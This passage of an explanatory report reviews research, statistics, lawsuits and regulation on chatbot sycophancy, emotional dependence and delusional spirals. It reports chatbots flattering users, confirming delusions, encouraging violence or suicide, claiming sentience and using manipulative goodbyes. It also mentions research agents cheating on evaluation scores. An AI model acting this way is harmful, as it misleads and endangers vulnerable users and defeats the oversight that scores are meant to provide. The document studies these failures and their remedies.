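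The researchers also looked for four conditions that might make distortion more likely. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200 and severe dependency in 1 in 2,500. Users treated Claude as an absolute authority in 1 in 3,900, and some called it "Master". The more severe the condition, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependency came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed.

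The problem may have grown during 2025. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise continued for months, so the new models can't fully explain it. A shift toward personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models also make fewer simple mistakes for users to complain about, so troubling conversations would make up a larger share of the sample.

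### From potential to harm

Some users said they had acted on a distortion. The researchers found signs of this for beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%) and for actions in about 1 in 5,600 (0.018%). They found none for value judgments. Some people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

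The researchers regard these rates as a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant. But classifier errors could make the measured rates too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 5,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would exceed the measured rate for actions.

A company that relied on users' ratings might learn about the messages users regretted but not about their delusions. Potentially distorting conversations got above-average ratings overall, but the ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. People who had adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings, presumably because they didn't think the beliefs were false.

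### How a delusion builds up

When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually did so by endorsing what they already thought, with words such as "CONFIRMED", and seldom by making something up. In most of these conversations, the problem got worse as the user built on each endorsement. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that friends, relatives and clinicians might introduce some doubt at this stage, whereas a chatbot tends to adopt the user's account of events.

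In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes his case and reports that the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who say AI has harmed them, has documented almost 300 delusional spirals. Serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths.

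To find out whether flattery alone could produce a spiral, Chandra and colleagues simulated a perfectly logical user who starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to how likely they think each claim is. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, even if it has to make something up. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates their belief accordingly:

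new odds of the false claim = old odds × 1.5 (if the answer supports it) or ÷ 1.5 (if it doesn't)

The 1.5 is 60% divided by 40%. Twelve more misleading answers than accurate ones raise the odds from even to about 130 to 1, which makes the user more than 99% sure of something false. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. It almost never happened to simulated users with an impartial chatbot, but it was significantly more common when just one answer in ten was sycophantic. When every answer was sycophantic, half of the simulated users spiralled, because the chatbot always confirmed whichever opinion they voiced first.

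Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but did not end it. If a user voices the false claim, an impartial chatbot gives them misleading evidence only 40% of the time, so they tend to drift back toward the truth. A chatbot that reports only true evidence but always picks whatever supports the user's view can find something misleading whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence points the wrong way. This happens 64% of the time, so the user becomes more confident in the false claim.

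Warning simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only in part. They still spiralled more than with an impartial chatbot when up to about half of its answers were sycophantic. When the share was higher, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling.

The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require poor reasoning, but it can't show how often spirals happen. Its simulated users learn about the world only from the chatbot, while most real people can also ask a spouse or read the news. Having fewer such sources may be one reason isolated people are more at risk.

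### Chat logs and clinics

Real delusional spirals involve more than a chatbot agreeing with its user. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to go on much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest. About one in three times that someone confided thoughts of violence, the chatbot's reply was encouraging.

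All 19 people said they had been harmed, so the study can't show how their conversations differed from long ones that ended well. Clinical records cover a wider group, and Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large sample of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at another medical center were first episodes of psychosis. Chatbots may help set off some first episodes, or people who have never had treatment may be less able to recognize a delusion. But the figure would mean little if most of the center's patients with psychosis were in a first episode.

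### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The last column of the table applies these rates to the company's 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
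| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer rates, and it warned that these might change materially as its methods and users changed. Some people fall into more than one row. The first two rows don't show what caused the distress, and any group of a billion people would include many who are psychotic or suicidal.

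How ChatGPT responds to these people matters more. OpenAI said that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. On a test about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's replies were acceptable, up from 77%. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* treated the remaining 9% as the rate at which ChatGPT fails to direct people to help. But OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Acceptability is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who graded the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

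### Children and teenagers

Estimates of how many minors use AI for companionship depend heavily on the question asked. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed 1,060 American teenagers and found that 72% had used an AI companion and 33% used one for social interaction and relationships, which included practising conversations and role-playing. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked a narrower question and found that 12% of teenagers had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

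Most children still prefer to confide in people. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Only 5% would take their feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first, but 16% of the least happy would. Among AI users, 37% had discussed such things with AI, and a quarter of that group sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Of the children who used AI every day, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. The report notes that lonely children may simply use AI more.

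There is little direct evidence of harm to minors. In the same survey, 17% of those who had used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK for their age, and only a third of them had told a trusted adult. In the 2025 survey, 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a bot said or did, but 80% spent more time with real friends than with bots (Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025)). These figures don't show how many children came to serious harm.

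OpenAI says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and under 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The low average doesn't rule out serious trouble for a few, and 2% of every million teenagers is 20,000.

The protections for those few seem unreliable. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards for users under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute found that it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted it (*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*). When they wrote about suicide or self-harm from over a dozen new accounts, the linked parents' accounts got no alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate and that most of the tests may have ended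 before then. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to activate.

### What the lawsuits allege

The most serious claims about minors concern individual deaths. In August 2025, a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters had sometimes missed content they should have blocked. It said it was strengthening both, but did not admit that these weaknesses had caused anyone's death.

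Seven more suits followed in November 2025, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI over users' safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). Florida sued the company that month, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14 (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). The states allege, but have not yet proved, that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states.

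### Did the chatbot cause it?

People in crisis often look for someone to talk to, and a chatbot is always available, so chatbot use and distress would be correlated even if chatbots did no harm. Delusions have also long involved the technology of the day. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper about a patient who believed in an "influencing machine" connected to the patient's bed by invisible wires. Unlike that imaginary machine, a chatbot really does answer and may agree. Torres's chatbot advised him to take more ketamine, which is hard to dismiss as a coincidence, although nobody can know what would have happened to him without the chatbot.

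Some people also get help from chatbots, and a count of harmful conversations leaves those cases out. In a randomized trial that Moore and colleagues cite, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a chatbot designed for therapy than people on a waiting list did. That result may not apply to a general-purpose assistant. But 39% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had told them where they could get mental health support.

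No ethical trial could assign people at risk of psychosis to a flattering chatbot, but OpenAI accidentally created something close to one in April 2025, when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that lasted only days. The company could check whether signs of psychosis or mania became more common during the update and less common afterward. A few days may be too short for a new delusion to form, but might be long enough to worsen an existing one.

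## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

OpenAI ended the April 2025 episode by restoring an older model, but a rollback works only if the company notices the problem and has a better version to restore. Companies can also change how they train models, test them before release and redesign the products around them, and governments can regulate these practices. The evidence is strongest for changes to training, although most of it comes from small models and simulated users. Few trials have tested the reminders and notices that laws on AI companions rely on.

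### Rewarding what people think later

In *RLHS*, evaluators rate an assistant's advice only after seeing a simulated outcome. The outcome doesn't depend on how the assistant described the choice, so the assistant no longer scores higher by exaggerating.

In a test of the method, 200 people used a chatbot to shop for items such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot ran on a small Llama 3 model trained on either immediate ratings or ratings made in hindsight. People rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their purchase met their needs.

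| Training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Later rating (1–5) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Hindsight training barely lowered the chatbot's immediate approval ratings, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. The method did little to stop the chatbot agreeing with people. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 70.0%, and the model trained with hindsight scored 66.7%.

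Using people's real later opinions is harder. Suppose a woman says in June that she regrets quitting her job in March. She had 200 conversations with her assistant that spring, and she also listened to her sister and her boss. Engineers can't tell which of the assistant's replies, if any, deserve a lower score. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem and think it explains why companies fall back on quick signals such as approval. They want every provider to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being, using measures such as regret and progress toward goals. They haven't built or tested such a mode. Companies would have to follow users for weeks or months and ask how their lives are going, which many users may not welcome.

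### Rewarding justified disagreement

Penalizing all agreement would produce an assistant that argues with people who are right, so training data has to distinguish sound claims from unsound ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an automatic grader that does this, and it matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. They suggest using such labels to rebalance preference data so that it doesn't reward agreement most where users need correcting. They did not test this by training a model on rebalanced data.

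The researchers did test the instructions given to AI judges, which can replace human raters in training. They trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that either emphasized or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the version trained with instructions emphasizing these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Rewriting a judge's instructions costs very little, but the benefit may also be small. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

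A company could also adjust the reward directly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues propose a constraint that stops training from raising sycophancy above the original model's level. In the earlier café example, subtracting 0.405 from the flattering answer's reward would keep flattery at its original 10% but would not remove it. Applying the penalty also requires knowing when the user is wrong, which is easier to judge in a question about the capital of France than in a quarrel between sisters.

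Even with perfect rewards, a company might still have a reason to let its assistant flatter users. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that wants its assistant to look reliable. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, they rarely check answers close to their existing views, so the company benefits from shading answers toward those views. Checking every answer equally doesn't make the assistant honest either, because it then benefits from sounding bolder than its evidence allows. The incentive fades as the assistant's actual reliability approaches the advertised level. If capabilities plateau, a company could close that gap by advertising a lower level of reliability.

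### Adjusting traits inside the model

Kirk and colleagues made an assistant warmer or colder by adding a list of numbers to its internal activations, and the same technique can make a model less agreeable. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used ready-made lists that push a model toward roles such as a skeptic or a judge. They gave two open models philosophical questions along with a user's opinion. Gemma 2 27B sided with the user 59.7% of the time. The skeptic list cut this by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for a list made specifically to reduce sycophancy.

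The other model, Qwen 3 32B, also became less agreeable when the researchers added random lists of the same strength, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the model. With the skeptic or judge list, Qwen still answered all 16 factual test questions correctly, but one role, applied too strongly, made it repeat "the truth that is the truth" over and over. The researchers didn't test whether steering damages general ability.

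A gentler method intervenes only when the model drifts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in models' activations that runs from their usual assistant manner to other personas. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code but moved away from it when users talked through emotional problems. The researchers set a floor on this movement:

new activations = old activations − v × min(position − floor, 0)

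Here v is the direction and "position" is how far the activations lie toward the assistant end. If the position is below the floor, the formula raises it to the floor; otherwise the last term is zero and the activations don't change. On two open models, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

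That figure comes from prompts meant to trick the model into playing harmful characters. For conversations that drifted into reinforcing delusions or encouraging isolation, the researchers gave individual examples but no overall rate. The idea is promising for vulnerable users, but researchers still need to measure whether it helps them.

### AI agents that look for fixes

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for better training methods. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, tested them by training a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared their scores. They could work for up to 48 hours. The best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen and worked on somewhat larger models. The agents' methods beat ideas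 from 28 experienced researchers, who couldn't refine theirs after seeing results. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

Sycophancy was the hardest of the ten alignment failures to reduce. The best method closed 26% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 82% for deception, according to an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (the later title drops "Reliably"). The target model was tiny by current standards, with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

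The best evidence on whether this carries over to deployed models comes from a test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for it over about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had roughly 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on simulated audits covering all ten failures. Anthropic's released version, which had full alignment training, closed 72%.

The approach can improve a large commercial model, but that doesn't show it would fix flattery in a personal assistant. The 65% figure combines ten failures, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training, which could include training on users' ratings. In the main experiments, sycophancy meant giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth. A model could improve at that and still flatter users in other ways, such as by telling them they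 were right to ignore their sister.

The agents also need a score that measures success well. Researchers at Arcadia Impact report in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* that such scores often fail to capture the intent of the task and that agents sometimes cheat to raise them. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, though none of the methods they reported came from cheating. For emotional reliance, the lack of a trustworthy test may be a bigger problem than a shortage of methods.

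### Tests that can stop a launch

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It doesn't appear to have named any launch it blocked for either reason, so outsiders can't judge how strict the tests are.

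Testing single answers for flattery is quick. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a rise in the flattery rate from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 test conversations with each version of the assistant, and software can simulate those in a day. But the test has to resemble real use. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, an increase that a launch test without memory would miss.

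Reliance takes longer to measure. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the effects of a warm manner changed over four weeks, and some appeared only with repeated use. Running a similar trial before each launch would delay the launch by at least a month. The delay would hurt a company less during a plateau than it would now, because no competitor could release a smarter model in the meantime.

### What the companies' written rules say

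OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override a root-level rule, users can explicitly switch off a user-level rule, and even hints in the context can override a guideline. The document prohibits using models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". The October version added a root-level section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

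The rules on flattery are weaker. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version, so a user could ask for flattery and get it. The Decoder reported that, under the same version, a model should be like "a firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that hands out praise. According to its own summary, OpenAI also wants its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda".

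Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. It asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while caring that they have other people too. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test is close to the definition of welcome influence used earlier and has the same weakness, because someone who has grown attached may sincerely endorse the attachment.

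There is little evidence of compliance. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. It states that personalization in ChatGPT should never override any rule ranked above a guideline, yet GPT-5.2 failed 59% of the deliberately difficult tests of sycophancy caused by memory. Conlon and Schwardmann found one-sided advice in models from both companies. Written rules give outsiders a standard to test models against, but they mostly govern what the model does. A company can still choose between two versions of a model by which one brings users back more often.

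### Reminders, memory limits and settings

Break reminders interrupt long chatbot sessions and suggest stopping. ChatGPT has shown them since August 2025, but there seems to be no published randomized trial of whether they shorten sessions or reduce reliance. The closest evidence comes from Allcott and colleagues' tool for limiting social media, which reduced use. However, that tool blocked the apps, whereas users can dismiss a reminder.

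Shi and colleagues propose a more specific notice that would appear when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. They also want assistants to encourage users periodically to share the same worry with a friend, a relative or a professional. No trial has tested either idea on people who start by using an assistant for tasks and come to confide in it, the pattern Shi and colleagues describe. In the student trial at UBC, texting another student every day reduced loneliness, but the researchers supplied the other student, and a suggestion to call a friend helps less when the user doesn't have one.

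Researchers have tested memory limits mostly on models rather than people. Strict filtering reduced flattery mainly by making memory almost useless, so keeping corrections in the notes looks like a better option. Shi and colleagues would limit what an assistant remembers between emotional support conversations because they expect memory to speed up attachment, but the trials by Kirk and by Akbulut found little sign that it does. A limit would also mean that grieving users had to explain who had died each time they returned.

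Style settings let people choose how much an assistant challenges them. Anderson and colleagues suggest three roles: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks problems through with the user, and a coach that pushes back. The coach would have to give reasons, and the user could always overrule it. Users can already get something similar by writing instructions. One that Shapira and colleagues used tells the model to treat the user's claims as "hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree".

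Most people chose the flattering assistant when they could compare assistants, and users were less satisfied with Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version. Settings let people choose for themselves, but they protect only those who want to be challenged.

In the experiments described earlier, AI labels did not make flattery less influential or political persuasion less effective, but showing people the chatbot's instructions did make it less persuasive.

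### What the laws require

Despite that evidence, American companion laws rely heavily on telling people that a chatbot isn't human.

| Law | Applies since | Covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | AI that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship | A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts; a notice at the start and at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human |
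| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | A notice if a reasonable person could be misled; a suicide protocol; for known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Any AI system | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |

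California also lets people sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

The European ban covers general assistants as well as companions, and it applies even if manipulation is a system's effect but not its purpose. But its threshold of significant harm is high. The "one more thing" goodbye surely falls below it, as does a nudge toward a sponsored novel. A companion that used deceptive pleas to keep a suicidal user from calling a relative would be a much stronger case.

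China's internet regulator went further in draft rules for humanlike chatbots, published in December 2025. The draft would bar companies from designing chatbots to create emotional dependence or replace social contact. It would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave, and would forbid companion services from obstructing a user who wants to go. Any final version may differ, but these provisions are more direct than either American law in addressing the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

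### Do companion laws cover the right products?

Shi and colleagues argue that SB 243 focuses on the wrong products and the wrong timescale. Most people who get emotional support from AI use a general assistant, and their preference for it may grow over many conversations that each look harmless. A law that covers only companion apps, or only single sessions, would miss this.

The criticism about products is partly about wording. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so an assistant that remembers its user and talks warmly about a breakup could well meet it. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but a pocket assistant has other uses. Shi and colleagues accept that the definition is fairly broad but want legislators to state clearly that it covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

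The criticism about time is harder to answer, because a reminder every three hours can't detect a change that takes three months. Shi and colleagues propose that companies warn new users that their preferences may shift, and publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with loneliness or less contact with people. They also want to separate emotional support conversations from engagement metrics, so that companies couldn't reward a model for prolonging them.

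Some of these proposals would reduce users' privacy. Software has to check every conversation for emotion in order to announce that one has become emotional. It would have to keep the results for months to track a person's gradual change. A list of people who are becoming dependent would be valuable to advertisers and dangerous if it leaked.

Free speech is another obstacle in the United States, where rules about what a chatbot may say to adults could face constitutional challenges. In May 2025, a federal judge in a case against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech, but the ruling did not settle the question.

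Remedies can also be paternalistic, since adults may prefer an assistant's company for good reasons. The month-long ChatGPT trial found that preferences shifted, but it did not show that personal conversations reduced socializing. A law that treated the shift itself as an injury would go beyond the evidence.

Rules can target company conduct, such as making it hard for users to say goodbye to an assistant or rewarding a model for longer emotional conversations. These rules don't require anyone to monitor users, and adults could still choose a warm assistant. But regulators would need to see training records and test results to enforce a rule about rewards.

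### Letting outsiders study real use

Most information about how people use assistants comes from the companies that sell them. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real conversations gathered outside the companies. Public collections, however, overrepresent casual use.

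In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its data: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), each group wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and how common each was. Anthropic could object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but not because a finding was embarrassing.

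The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. In Oxford's early results, users tended to feel positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, and Claude judged both sides of the conversation. METR studied how much time coding agents save.

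Privacy protection seems to have worked. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Anthropic removed or edited categories covering about 3% to 4% of conversations in each study, mostly to avoid revealing how people had got around its safeguards.

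The protection made the research slower and harder to check. Nobody could read the conversations behind a surprising category to see whether a badly worded question had produced it. If a question forces Claude to name a fault in every conversation, Claude will name one even when there is none. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and hasn't decided whether it can expand it. It also chose the partners itself, from groups it already knew.

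The biggest limitation of the research on emotional reliance is that each study drew a random sample of conversations and did not follow the same people over time. The pilot therefore couldn't show whether anyone was turning to Claude more and to friends less. A company could test this by randomly giving some consenting users a less flattering or less warm version for several months and letting outside researchers survey both groups about their friendships, decisions and regrets. Companies already run similar A/B tests to measure ratings and return visits.
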